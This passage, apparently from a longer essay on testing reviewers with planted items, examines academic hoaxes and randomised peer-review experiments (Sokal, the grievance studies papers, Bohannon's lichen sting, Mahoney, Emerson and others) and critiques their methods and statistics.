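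Sokal's essay holds up fairly well against this objection because its blunders are easy to check. In another of the *Lingua Franca* letters, the philosophers Paul Boghossian (not the Peter Boghossian of the 2018 hoax) and Thomas Nagel cited a passage that confuses the "pro-choice" position on abortion with the axiom of choice in set theory. The axiom concerns whether one can form a set by taking exactly one member from each set in a collection of non-overlapping sets. Readers can see that this has nothing to do with abortion whether or not they share Sokal's politics.

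Boghossian and Nagel were also replying to the literary theorist Stanley Fish, who had argued that publishing depends on trust and that Sokal had abused it. They agreed that referees must usually take reports of experiments on trust, since they can't check whether the author did what he describes. But Sokal had offered an argument, not experimental results, and everything a reader needed to judge it was on the page. This defence doesn't cover all of the 2018 hoax papers, because the hoaxers invented data for some of them.

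### Twenty papers in a year

The later project began with another single hoax. In 2017 Peter Boghossian, a philosopher at Portland State University, and the writer James Lindsay published "The conceptual penis as a social construct" in *Cogent Social Sciences*. They presented it as discrediting gender studies, but the journal covers the social sciences in general, so the paper's acceptance was poor evidence about gender studies. They then joined Helen Pluckrose, the editor of the online magazine *Areo*, for a larger attempt.

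In *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship*, Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian (2018) used "grievance studies" for fields that, in their view, pick culture apart to diagnose oppression based on identity. They wrote that many people could already see a problem in these fields but that strong evidence was lacking, so they had spent a year writing papers and publishing them in respected peer-reviewed journals. According to the sociologist al-Gharbi (2018), they offered the acceptances as proof that groupthink, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning define sociology and research on race, gender and sexuality.

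In some ways the grievance studies hoax was a better test than Sokal's. It targeted many journals, and they used referees. The hoaxers also wrote under invented names or borrowed the name of Richard Baldwin, a retired history professor, so editors could not be swayed by a famous author.

They had planned to continue until January 2019, but a reporter from the *Wall Street Journal* found that one of their authors, "Helen Wilson", did not exist, and they went public in October 2018. Of the 20 papers, journals had published four and accepted three more, six had failed, and seven were still under review. They described the six failures as "retired as fatally flawed or beyond repair", according to Times Higher Education.

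"Retired" is more accurate than "rejected" because the authors could revise a rejected paper using the referees' comments and try another journal. In *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2021), the sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz examined the reviews and editorial decisions on the project's website and counted 21 final decisions, with seven acceptances and 14 rejections. He found that the authors, who had academic training in neighbouring disciplines, learned fairly quickly what an acceptable article needed when they followed the referees' advice closely. Their hoaxes gradually became harder to distinguish from serious papers.

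This makes it hard to say what the journals got wrong. If a manager plants a letter that states the wrong refund, the refund stays wrong however often she improves the prose. A theoretical paper has no single figure that can stay wrong while the authors revise the rest, and a referee who asks for a better argument may get one. Submitting a paper repeatedly also raises its chance of acceptance, even if the paper doesn't improve. If each journal has a 20% chance of accepting a paper, sending it to three in turn gives it a 49% chance of acceptance.

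In a paper on "rape culture" at dog parks in Portland, Oregon, its fictional author, Wilson, claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours watching dogs mount one another and recording how their owners reacted. She also claimed to have inspected the genitals of almost 10,000 dogs while asking the owners about their sexuality. From this she concluded that dog parks condone rape, and suggested that dog-training methods might help train men out of sexual violence. One referee praised the paper as innovative and well written and urged publication. *Gender, Place & Culture* published it and named it one of the leading articles for the journal's 25th anniversary.

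The other, "Who Are They to Judge?", appeared in *Fat Studies* under Baldwin's name and contained no data. It argued that only oppressive social norms make people admire built-up muscle more than built-up fat, and proposed a form of bodybuilding in which fat people would display their bodies without competing. One referee enjoyed it and agreed with most of the argument, but objected to the phrase "final frontier" because of its colonial associations. That referee had clearly read the paper with some care. People disagree about whether the idea was ridiculous, and therefore about whether the referee missed a flaw.

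### Disputes over the method

Critics most often objected that the project had no control group. Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, said that by the hoaxers' own standards nothing could be concluded from it scientifically. The hoaxers sent no sound papers to the same journals, so nobody knows whether the referees preferred good work to bad. They also sent no versions with conclusions the referees would probably dislike, such as a dog park paper with the same observations and an anti-feminist conclusion. Randomised experiments with referees have used matched pairs of this kind. Without them, the acceptances don't show whether the referees favoured feminist conclusions, were lenient with everyone, or trusted the data they were given.

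The political scientist Yascha Mounk answered that the hoaxers had never promised such an experiment. They had shown that it was "possible" to get such papers into leading journals in these fields, which he thought was embarrassing enough. This is a good defence of a smaller claim than the one al-Gharbi attributes to them. A handful of acceptances can prove that journals let bad papers through, but not that bias is the reason, still less that bias defines whole disciplines. For sociology, the results even point the other way, since, as Mounk noted, sociology journals had rejected every paper they received.

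The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. Seven of the 20 papers were accepted, or 35%, but another seven were still under review. Among the 13 papers with a known fate, the share is 54%. Lagerspetz counted decisions instead of papers and found seven acceptances in 21, or 33%. Even if the journals had been chosen at random and every decision had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 57%. It is unclear how the authors chose the journals, and decisions on successive versions of one paper are not independent. There is also no figure from another field for comparison.

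Critics who took up that last point usually began with the invented data. The journalist Daniel Engber wrote in *Slate* that peer review offers almost no protection against fraud, and that the same sting would have worked in nearly any empirical discipline. The biologist Carl Bergstrom argued that peer review is not meant to catch fraud, and that science corrects itself when others try to repeat the work. Three of the four published papers reported fieldwork or interviews that never happened, and editors at one of the journals later said the false data had influenced their decision. Lagerspetz likewise found that papers claiming to use empirical data did better.

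This objection is strong, but it doesn't cover everything. *Fat Studies* and the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* both accepted papers without data, the latter an essay on the ethics of satire. Accepting the dog park paper was also less excusable than accepting an ordinary fraud. Ten thousand inspections in 1,000 hours means one every six minutes throughout the study, each with an interview about the owner's sexuality. A referee who took every number on trust could still have asked how that was done, or why the behaviour of dogs should guide the training of men. Engber's comparison with other disciplines was as untested as the hoaxers', because nobody had sent equivalent fakes to economics or psychology journals.

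Geoff Cole, a psychologist at the University of Essex, raised a more basic difficulty in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*. He describes the project as a test of whether editors and referees will support "ludicrous" ideas such as fat bodybuilding. Such a test works only if the ideas are ludicrous, and Cole did not think this one was. He had been sceptical about the field's use of the word "fat", but after reading the Baldwin paper because of the publicity, he agreed with many of the field's arguments. In 2020 he called for *Fat Studies* to reinstate the paper, which it had retracted.

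The hoaxers agreed with him in their reply, *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated* (2021). They defended their methods but accepted that the project should not be understood as a set of hoaxes and that the journal should restore the article. They still described it as satire meant to expose a lack of rigour, which is difficult to reconcile with restoring it. If the paper deserves its place in the journal, the referees were right to approve it, and their approval should not count as a failure. The paper could instead be kept as a typical example of the field's bad arguments, but someone would then have to show that the arguments are bad without relying on the fact that they were written as a joke.

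A tester can deal with this in advance by having independent judges assess the items without knowing which are planted. Dong, Lin and Lee did something similar when they screened their falsified AI scores and discarded the invalid ones. Judges from gender studies might have accepted the fat bodybuilding paper, and judges from outside the field might have rejected it along with some sincere articles. Readers would have learned more from either result than from the hoaxers' own opinion of their work.

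The hoaxers' public descriptions of their papers were also disputed. Their most notorious success was "Our Struggle Is My Struggle", a paper accepted by the social work journal *Affilia*, which they described as part of a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* rewritten in feminist language. According to one referee's report on Cole's *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023), Cole maintains that the hoaxers were wrong to say they had got sections of *Mein Kampf* past journals by swapping a few words. He also disputes other claims, including that a journal had accepted an endorsement of chaining students to the classroom floor. If he is right, the press often judged the referees by inaccurate descriptions of the papers they had reviewed.

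The same problem affected the referees' comments. "Rubbing One Out" argued that men who fantasise about women without their consent commit a form of violence. David Schieber, one of its two referees, recommended against it, and the journal turned it down. He had tried to be helpful, and later found his encouraging remarks among the hoaxers' evidence. He complained that they had made his advice into "an indictment of my field". To their credit, the hoaxers put the reviews online, so Lagerspetz could check them. Still, kind phrases are weak evidence without a baseline. Referees often soften a rejection with praise, and nobody compared these reports with the same journals' reports on ordinary papers.

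Lagerspetz concluded that the project was flawed in both method and ethics and had failed to provide the evidence it sought. (Portland State found that Boghossian had broken its rules on research with human subjects, but that does not bear on what the results can support.) Lagerspetz did find that journals with higher impact factors, whose recent articles are cited more often, were more likely to reject the papers, which suggests that the journals were not all equally lax. But the order of submission could also explain this pattern. If the papers went to prestigious journals first, the less prestigious ones received later and better drafts, and would have accepted more of them even with the same standards.

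Neither hoax had controls, but this did not hurt its reception in the press. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner compared Sokal's hoax with an earlier study by William Epstein, who had sent fictitious articles to social work journals far more systematically but received little media attention. Hilgartner's explanation was that people ask for less evidence, and forgive more deception, when they already dislike the target.

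## Stings on many journals at once

Sokal had tested one journal with one essay. In 2013 John Bohannon, a reporter for *Science*, sent versions of one bad paper to 304 journals. Three decades earlier, two psychologists had sent journals good papers that those same journals had already published.

### The lichen paper

Bohannon's investigation, *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), covered open-access journals that charge authors a fee. Because these journals are free to read and rely on author fees, a publisher earns more by accepting more papers. In an interview, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013), Bohannon said he began after a Nigerian biologist complained of feeling scammed by one such publisher.

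Bohannon wanted a dull, credible paper that any competent referee would reject. Hundreds of identical submissions might have given him away, but very different ones would have made the journals hard to compare. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) quotes his template, in which molecule X from lichen species Y inhibits the growth of cancer cell Z. A computer program filled in the blanks, and the scientific content stayed the same. He invented the authors and their African institutions. He chose Africa partly to repeat the biologist's experience and partly because an American or European scientist who didn't appear on Google would look suspicious.

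The text described an effect that grew with the dose, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. The fictional researchers had also dissolved their molecule in alcohol but given the comparison cells no alcohol, so the alcohol alone could explain the result. They still presented the drug as ready to test on patients.

When a journal asked for changes to the layout, Bohannon made them. When a referee raised a serious scientific problem, he sent back a version with more photographs of lichens and more detail on methods but left the fatal flaws in, according to CJR's *Openly accessible* (2013). Unlike the grievance studies papers, the lichen paper therefore did not become sounder with revision.

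### Which journals to count

By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 were still considering it, and the websites of the other 29 seemed to be abandoned. Bohannon found signs of any review at only 106 journals, and only 36 sent comments that identified a scientific problem. The acceptance rate depends on which of these journals are counted.

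| Journals counted | Number | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that received the paper | 304 | 157 | 52% |
| Those that reached a decision | 255 | 157 | 62% |
| Those that showed any sign of review | 106 | about 74 | 70% |
| Those whose reviews noted a scientific problem | 36 | 16 | 44% |

National Geographic (2013) used as its denominator the 255 journals that had reached a decision, which is reasonable because a journal with an abandoned website can't review a paper. Bohannon was less consistent. In the interview he said "over 60%" of the full set of publishers had failed, but he later gave the figure as 157 out of 304, which is 52%. If all 49 undecided journals had eventually accepted the paper, the share would have been 68%. At least one of them, which he had classed as dead, did accept it after the story came out.

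Journals that reviewed the paper accepted it more often than those that showed no sign of review, 70% against about 56%. This doesn't show that review made matters worse, because an editor who saw through the paper could reject it at once, which left the more credulous journals overrepresented among those that sent it to referees. Counting only reviewed submissions would leave out some of the best decisions in the study. An audit of AI overseers would make the same mistake if it left out plants that a supervisor had stopped before they reached the reviewer.

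The last row of the table counts the 36 journals that had a written record of the problem, and 16 of them accepted the paper anyway. The other 141 acceptances came from journals with no scientific objection on record, so most of the journals that accepted the paper probably didn't look for flaws or didn't understand them, rather than knowingly letting one pass. Even when Bohannon, still posing as the author, told the editor of the *Journal of Biochemical and Pharmacological Research* that the paper was fatally flawed and should be retracted, the editor replied that a correction would do.

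### Disputes over the targets

Bohannon had chosen publishers from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which was meant to list respectable journals, and from the librarian Jeffrey Beall's list of possible "predatory" publishers. The directory supplied 167 publishers, Beall's list supplied 121, and 16 appeared on both. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory.

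Some critics found the overall result unsurprising because so many of the targets were already under suspicion. Bohannon replied that the objection would be persuasive if nearly all the acceptances had come from Beall's list. The 45% figure is therefore better evidence against their objection than the overall rate, because nobody had told libraries to distrust the directory.

A trade body, the Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association, objected that Bohannon had not chosen the journals at random. He answered that he had approached every fee-charging open-access publisher he could find that published in English and had a medical, biological or chemical journal, so he had not taken a sample. At each publisher he had picked the journal that best suited a paper on lichens and cancer. This answers the objection, but he had surveyed publishers, and a reader may care more about articles. If nine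 journals that each print 20 articles a year accept the paper and one that prints 2,000 rejects it, 90% of the journals have failed, but they print only 8% of the articles.

Bohannon called this the most legitimate criticism he had heard and said someone should do the analysis. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the open-access publisher PLOS, expected the analysis to make the result look much less worrying, because PLOS and two other large open-access publishers had rejected the paper. Bohannon pointed out that journals belonging to Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage had accepted it.

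Each publisher also received only one paper, which is too few to judge it by. A careless publisher can still reject a bad paper, so Davis (2013), in *Open Access "Sting" Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities*, was wrong to take the 18% of Beall's publishers that rejected this one as a sign that Beall was falsely accusing nearly one in five. Suppose 90% of the publishers on the list are careless and accept nine in ten such papers, while the other 10% are careful and accept one in 20. About 82% would then accept the paper, as they did, but about half of those that rejected it would be careless. An acceptance is stronger evidence, because a careful journal should almost never accept a paper this bad. The directory removed 114 journals after the sting.

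Using the same flaws in every submission made the journals comparable, but it also meant that the sting tested the 304 journals only on those flaws. They might have done better on a paper with different flaws, or much worse on one with subtler flaws.

The most prominent objection was that Bohannon had sent nothing to subscription journals. He told Retraction Watch that he had considered it, but that those journals usually take months to decide, and sometimes more than a year. He also denied making any claim about which kind of journal was better. He asked The Scholarly Kitchen whether he would need horses as a control group to find out "what proportion of zebras were infected by a disease." One reader answered that horses would be useful, because if they were equally infected, the problem would not be specific to zebras.

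Both are right, but about different questions. Without testing other journals, Bohannon could measure how many fee-charging journals failed, but he couldn't show that charging fees or being open access made them fail. *Science* blurred this distinction by announcing in its press release that the article "exposes the dark side of open-access publishing". Bohannon told CJR that he regretted not making his focus on fees clearer. Medical Xpress (2013) complained that a crucial caveat came only at the end of his article, where the biologist David Roos said he strongly suspected that the worst subscription journals would do equally badly.

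Nobody had tested that suspicion. *The Science Peer Review Sting*, a commentary on the article, proposed a comparison with subscription journals of similar field, age and impact factor, and predicted that the fee-charging journals would still accept more. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, argues that established journals have little to boast about, citing an experiment in which *BMJ* referees found on average only about three of nine major errors planted in a paper. But a referee who finds three major errors may well reject the paper, so the experiment doesn't show how many established journals would have accepted Bohannon's paper.

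### What the fee tested

Sokal had presented himself to the editors of *Social Text* as an ally. With Bohannon's paper, the publisher stood to make money from acceptance, and there is no reason to think that editors had strong views on its subject, lichens. The sting therefore tested the diligence of people whose employer profits from acceptances. Their position is closer to that of a reviewer under pressure to clear a queue than to that of one who agrees with what she reads.

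Bohannon's sting didn't show how much the fee mattered, because every journal in the study charged one. He could have asked half of the journals to waive it. If those journals had rejected the paper more often, the fee would have been part of the explanation, but if both halves had accepted it equally often, carelessness would have been a more likely explanation. The sting also didn't show how the invented African authors affected the results. Some editors may have been harsher on unknown authors from poorer countries, and others may have seen them as easy customers.

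Other testers have planted much cruder papers. SCIgen, a program that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2005, generates computer science papers of grammatical nonsense, complete with graphs and citations. A conference accepted one that year without review. Rejecting such a paper takes almost no skill, so it tests only whether anyone read it. It may not reliably test even that, because a conference in 2008 accepted a SCIgen paper with a referee's report that repeated its nonsense approvingly and asked for clearer transitions. By 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE were withdrawing more than 120 generated papers, which academics had apparently used to lengthen their publication lists.

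### Published papers, submitted again

*Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (Peters and Ceci, 1982) used 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different well-regarded journal. Peters and Ceci replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. These journals rejected about 80% of all submissions and let referees see who had written them.

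Only three of the 38 editors and referees (8%) recognised an article, but one person's recognition was enough to end the test for that article, so three of the 12 articles (25%) were detected. The other nine went through review, and the journals rejected eight. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

Armstrong (1982) reports in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions* that no journal rejected an article for adding nothing new, although that would have been a valid reason. Armstrong described the study to 22 professors, most of them editors or associate editors, as if it were only a proposal, and asked them to predict the result. On average they expected journals to detect 66% of the articles, to reject 42% of those they reviewed, and to give "nothing new" as the reason for 46% of the rejections, which was less accurate overall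 than answering 50% to every question.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the study in 1982 with dozens of commentaries, after *Science* and *American Psychologist* rejected it. Peters and Ceci suspected bias against unknown authors and institutions. One commentator, Beyer, thought the result was unsurprising given high rejection rates and scarce space, and another, Presser, warned against mistaking random error for bias.

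Armstrong noted that one acceptance in nine, or 11%, is not significantly different from the journals' usual rate of 20%. If they had accepted papers by lottery at that usual rate, they would have taken one or none of the nine 44% of the time. This does not excuse the journals, because a lottery ignores quality. If they had been even moderately consistent, with a 50% chance of accepting again what they had accepted before, they would have taken one or none only 2% of the time.

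Armstrong still thought bias was the best explanation, partly because the referees agreed with each other. Both referees of the accepted paper supported it, and both referees of each of the other eight papers opposed it. If the two favourable reports had been distributed at random among the 18, the chance of both being for the same paper would have been one in 17. So the referees of each paper were probably responding to something they both saw, which could have been the author's name, the institution or the paper itself.

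Armstrong looked to the accepted paper for evidence of prejudice against obscure institutions. Its supposed author was Wade Johnston of the University of North Dakota, which eight of nine Wharton colleagues picked as the most prestigious of six institutions used in the study. But another paper that nobody recognised had also first gone out under that university's name, and its journal rejected it. Two papers are too few to show whether prejudice affected the decisions. Armstrong wanted someone to repeat the study at journals that hide authors' names from referees. If those journals also rejected most of the articles, prejudice against obscure institutions could not be the main reason.

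Peters and Ceci had promised confidentiality to get information from some journals, so Armstrong could not see which papers they had used or what the referees had written. He asked how anyone could be sure that they had done the study at all.

### Why plant sound work?

Bohannon's sting and the test by Peters and Ceci each measured only one of the two error rates, so a journal could have had a perfect record in the first by rejecting everything, or in the second by accepting everything. Journals that reached a decision on the lichen paper rejected it 38% of the time. Their *d′*, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, would be zero if they also rejected 38% of sound papers and about 1.3 if they rejected only 5%. Bohannon could have estimated the rejection rate for sound papers by also sending out a repaired version of the paper, with a proper comparison group and a graph that matched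 the text.

Sound plants also have practical advantages. They don't raise the error rate in the queue, so they give reviewers no reason to become stricter. If one gets through, nobody receives a wrong refund.

A tester who plants sound items to measure false alarms has to know that they are sound. Peters and Ceci relied on the fact that each journal had accepted its article before, but the first referees may have been wrong. If an article had serious methodological flaws, the second referees were right to reject it. The study shows that the journals contradicted themselves, but not which decision was the mistake. Similarly, a manager who sent approved letters back through the queue with the customers' names changed would learn only whether her reviewers were consistent. To measure their false alarm rate, she would first need someone to check those letters against the customers' accounts.

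## Randomised experiments with planted manuscripts

In his sting, Bohannon sent every journal a paper with the same flaws and the same conclusion, so his results can't show whether a different conclusion would have changed the decisions. To test this in a randomised experiment, the tester writes versions of a manuscript that differ only in their results and randomly assigns one to each referee. If one group then judges the methods more leniently, either the results swayed them or that group happened to contain more lenient referees. Chance is a less likely explanation when the groups are larger.

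### The puzzle paper

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether rewards backfire. Some thought a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles loses interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Behaviourists, who used rewards to change how people act, replied that rewards often increase interest. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) used this dispute to test referees. He chose 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods, and asked them to review a short paper supposedly submitted for a book.

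The paper described an invented experiment with preschool children. For four weeks, some children won toys for solving more puzzles, some could play with the puzzles but won nothing, and the rest had no access to them. After a six-week break, all the children could use the puzzles, without prizes.

Mahoney wrote five versions with the same introduction and methods, and assigned 15 referees to each. In the congenial version, the results favoured rewards. For the uncongenial version, he swapped the data of the children who had won toys with the data of those who had only had access to the puzzles. Another version had no results section, and he told its referees that the editor would judge the results later. The last two had ambiguous results, which he interpreted in favour of the behaviourists in one discussion section and in favour of their critics in the other.

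He received 67 reviews. In the table, scores for methods run from 0 (poor) to 6 (good), and scores for recommendations run from 0 (reject) to 6 (accept without revision).

| Version | Average score for methods | Average recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial results | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Uncongenial results | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous results, congenial discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 |
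| Ambiguous results, uncongenial discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Referees scored identical methods 1.8 points higher when the results supported behaviourism. One referee called that version "a very fine study", while a referee of the other version wrote that "there are so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin.

Referees who saw no results recommended the paper about as favourably as those who saw congenial results. This suggests that uncongenial results lowered support for the paper, rather than that congenial results raised it. The two ambiguous versions got the lowest recommendations, and the discussion section made no significant difference to them.

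The size of the effect on the methods score is very uncertain. Mahoney's printed confidence intervals must be wrong, because he centred each on the test statistic instead of the difference between the averages. Recalculated from his other figures, the 95% interval for the 1.8-point difference runs from just above zero to about 3.5 points, which is more than half the scale.

Referees also disagreed a great deal. Agreement between their ratings of the methods was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement, although they had predicted 0.69. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of experiments on peer review, points out that because the referees varied so much and each group had so few, a few harsh referees in one group could have produced the differences.

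Boudreau also doubts that the referees all held the beliefs Mahoney attributed to them. Mahoney inferred their views from their work for the journal without asking them. One comment he printed supports this doubt. A referee who had seen no results wrote that the paper would merit publication only if the rewarded children's performance got worse, which was the result Mahoney expected referees to dislike.

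### An error nobody planned

Mahoney's most interesting result came from a typing mistake. The methods section gave the number of children as eight, but the procedure required a number divisible by three. Referees who received results could also see a table with data for 12 children. When Mahoney checked afterwards, only 25% of the referees who read congenial results had pointed out the contradiction, compared with 71.4% of those who read uncongenial ones.

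These percentages come from very few referees. No group had more than 15, so 25% must mean 1 of 4, 2 of 8 or 3 of 12, and 71.4% must mean 5 of 7 or 10 of 14. The other three groups returned 41 of the 67 reviews, leaving 26 for these two, and only 12 and 14 add up to 26. So 3 of 12 referees noticed the error in the congenial version and 10 of 14 noticed it in the uncongenial one. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4.7% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for significance. If one more referee had noticed the error in the congenial version, the figure would have been about 11%.

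The ambiguous versions show the opposite pattern. Seven of 13 referees noticed the error when the discussion was congenial, and four of 14 when it was not. Pooled, the two comparisons show that 40% of referees noticed it in a congenial paper and 50% in an uncongenial one, which is not evidence of an effect. Pooling may be unfair to Mahoney, since the discussion sections hardly affected the ratings and perhaps nobody found the ambiguous papers congenial. Still, the famous comparison of 25% with 71% is one of two that he could have reported on its own, and the two had opposite results.

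Boudreau describes the contradiction as deliberately inserted, but Mahoney himself said he had overlooked it. The accident had one advantage, which is that the error was natural and nobody had chosen it for being easy or hard to find.

### Referees on both sides

If the referees' beliefs explained their preference, opponents of behaviourism should have preferred the opposite version, but Mahoney recruited none. Perhaps most psychologists of the time, whatever their school, would have found the uncongenial version less convincing, for example because it conflicted with studies they knew.

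Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) had already run an experiment of this kind, although Mahoney thought his was the first controlled one on the subject. They sent more and less liberal referees a brief report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists with that of other students. Half the copies swapped the two groups throughout the results and discussion, which reversed the finding about which group was better off. The referees believed they were trying out a new evaluation form.

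The referees' politics sometimes affected whether they thought the report publishable, but had little effect on how they rated it against specific criteria of scientific quality. In Mahoney's experiment, by contrast, the results also affected the ratings of the methods. The form may have helped by making referees answer one question at a time. Or the referees may have answered the specific questions honestly and then ignored their answers when deciding, a pattern Dong and colleagues suspected among the experts who disagreed with an AI score but kept their own.

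In 1993 J. J. Koehler asked 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics to evaluate a hypothetical telepathy experiment, in which a "receiver" tries to sense what a "sender" is thinking of, according to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). The experiment was either well or badly designed and either did or didn't find evidence of telepathy. Both sides gave better ratings to studies that agreed with them, so the same positive result raised one side's ratings and lowered the other's. This is hard to explain unless their beliefs were responsible.

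Sceptics showed the stronger preference, though the difference between the two sides could be due to chance. Only about 74 of the parapsychologists (38%) and 39 of the sceptics (30%) replied, and they were spread over at least four versions. They also knew the study was hypothetical, and no author's career depended on what they wrote.

Counting complaints can be a misleading way to measure scrutiny. In Koehler's experiment, most written comments were negative, and the well-designed studies did not attract significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed ones.

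Larger experiments have since recruited people from both sides of politics, though not as journal referees. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies with 4,010 partisans. Some rated the quality of a piece of research before learning its results, and others afterwards. The ratings made beforehand served as a benchmark, much as Mahoney's version without results could have done with more referees. People who knew the results were swayed by their prior beliefs, which can be a good reason to doubt a result. They were also swayed, independently, by what they wanted to be true, which isn't a good reason.

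An experiment with 723 psychology undergraduates came closer to showing what kind of bias this is. The students rated summaries of fictional studies with left-leaning or right-leaning findings and strong or weak methods. They found politically agreeable research more credible, but they also gave strong methods much more credit than weak ones, and there was no sign that agreement reduced this difference. That looks more like leniency than a reduced ability to tell strong methods from weak ones. But rating summaries is easier than finding an error planted in a full paper.

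### Five errors in a paper about antibiotics

Emerson, Leopold and colleagues (2010) tested far more referees than Mahoney and included errors on purpose. They invented a trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. Every patient received a dose before the operation, and half received antibiotics for another 24 hours. They wrote one version of the manuscript in which one regimen worked better and another in which there was no clear difference.

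The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five errors. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, only a trained referee who read carefully would find them. Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon, chose the question because surgeons disagreed about it, so either answer should have interested them. The team sent the manuscript to 238 referees at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reviews.

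| | One regimen better | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Referees who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the identical methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

All three differences are statistically significant. Referees found only half as many errors when the trial had a positive result, but they found very few in either version. They missed 83% of the errors in the no-difference paper and 92% in the positive one.

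The odds of noticing an error (the chance of noticing it divided by the chance of missing it) were about 2.3 times as high with the less welcome results in the antibiotics experiment, and 7.5 times as high in Mahoney's main comparison. With only 26 referees, Mahoney's figure is compatible with anything from about 1.3 to 43, so the two experiments don't conflict. The smaller effect is the better guide, because a test with 26 people can reach statistical significance only if the observed difference happens to be very large.

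Referees who want to reject a paper have to give reasons, which could have inflated the number of errors they reported in the no-difference version. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The share of referees who declined to recommend the paper was about 17 percentage points higher for the no-difference version. If these additional referees accounted for all the extra errors, each would have had to list about two and a half more than everyone else, which is half of all the errors in the paper.

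A bigger problem is that nobody asked the referees which regimen they believed in, so we don't know whether the positive result was "congenial" to them. They may have preferred a trial that gave surgeons something to act on, or one that they thought readers would want. The experiment shows that referees search less carefully for errors in a paper with a positive result. It supports the claim about agreement only if they were also hoping for that result.

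Things other than agreement can lower scrutiny too. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an experiment in which Scandinavian referees received the same paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version higher and more often missed the errors he had planted in it. The conclusions were the same in both versions, so agreement can't explain the difference. Mahoney had suspected something similar, a "halo effect" in which a good impression of one part of a paper spreads to the rest. If so, congenial conclusions may be one of several features that make readers less critical, along with fluent writing and a respectable source.

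The effect also varied between the two journals, which serve the same specialty. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of referees recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, a gap that might be due to chance. Since every version contained errors, the experiment can't separate a change in leniency from a change in the ability to spot errors.

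### A weaker effect at a psychology conference

Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz organised a psychology conference in 2015 and added an invented abstract to the real submissions, an experiment they describe in *Metascience on Peer Review* (2020). Each of 127 reviewers saw the abstract with either a statistically significant or a non-significant result. Some versions presented the study as original and others as a replication, which made no difference to the ratings.

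The version with significant results scored about one point higher on a ten-point scale. In *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, Neuroskeptic quotes the organisers' conclusion that the bias was small and unlikely to have much affected which abstracts the conference accepted. They are right that the average difference was small, but the experiment could not measure it precisely. With a p-value of 0.039, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points.

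Bias could be greater at this conference than at a journal, because abstracts of at most 300 words gave reviewers little to judge besides the result. But it could also be smaller, because the organisers were unusually committed to reforming research practice and their reviewers may have known that journals neglect null results. The keynote speaker had been Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger on this subject. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers detect errors, because none were planted.

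Records of real submissions suggest that bias among referees can have little effect on what a journal publishes. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, found that referees gave more favourable recommendations to papers with statistically significant results. Yet editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers before any referee saw them, and peer review as a whole had little effect on the distribution of results. This comparison was not randomised, so the papers with significant results may have been better in other ways.

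### How many errors referees find

Several medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts without varying the conclusion. The results indicate roughly how many errors referees miss even when nobody is trying to please them.

Boudreau describes a 1998 experiment in which William Baxt and colleagues sent referees at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented trial of the drug propranolol for migraine. It contained 10 major errors and 13 minor ones. For instance, the fictional researchers had flipped a coin at midnight to decide which treatment everyone would receive the next day. Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent *BMJ* referees three papers in turn, each with nine major errors and five minor ones.

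| Experiment | Reviews | Errors planted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt | 203 | 10 major | 32% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | about 600 | 9 major | 29% |
| Emerson, no-difference version | 210 for both versions | 5 | 17% |
| Emerson, positive version | 210 for both versions | 5 | 8% |

The first three figures are surprisingly close given that each team chose its own errors, but each figure averages over easy and hard errors. In the three *BMJ* papers, the error that referees detected most often was biased randomisation, which over 60% of those who recommended rejection identified. Referees were much more likely to miss errors about a study's context.

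Missing an error is also different from approving the paper. Baxt's referees missed about two-thirds of the major errors, but only 15 of the referees, about 7%, recommended acceptance. Boudreau calculates that three such referees deciding by majority vote would accept the paper only about 1.5% of the time. His main point is sound, but his estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that referees judge the same paper independently and ignores that a flawed paper can also survive when they ask for revisions.

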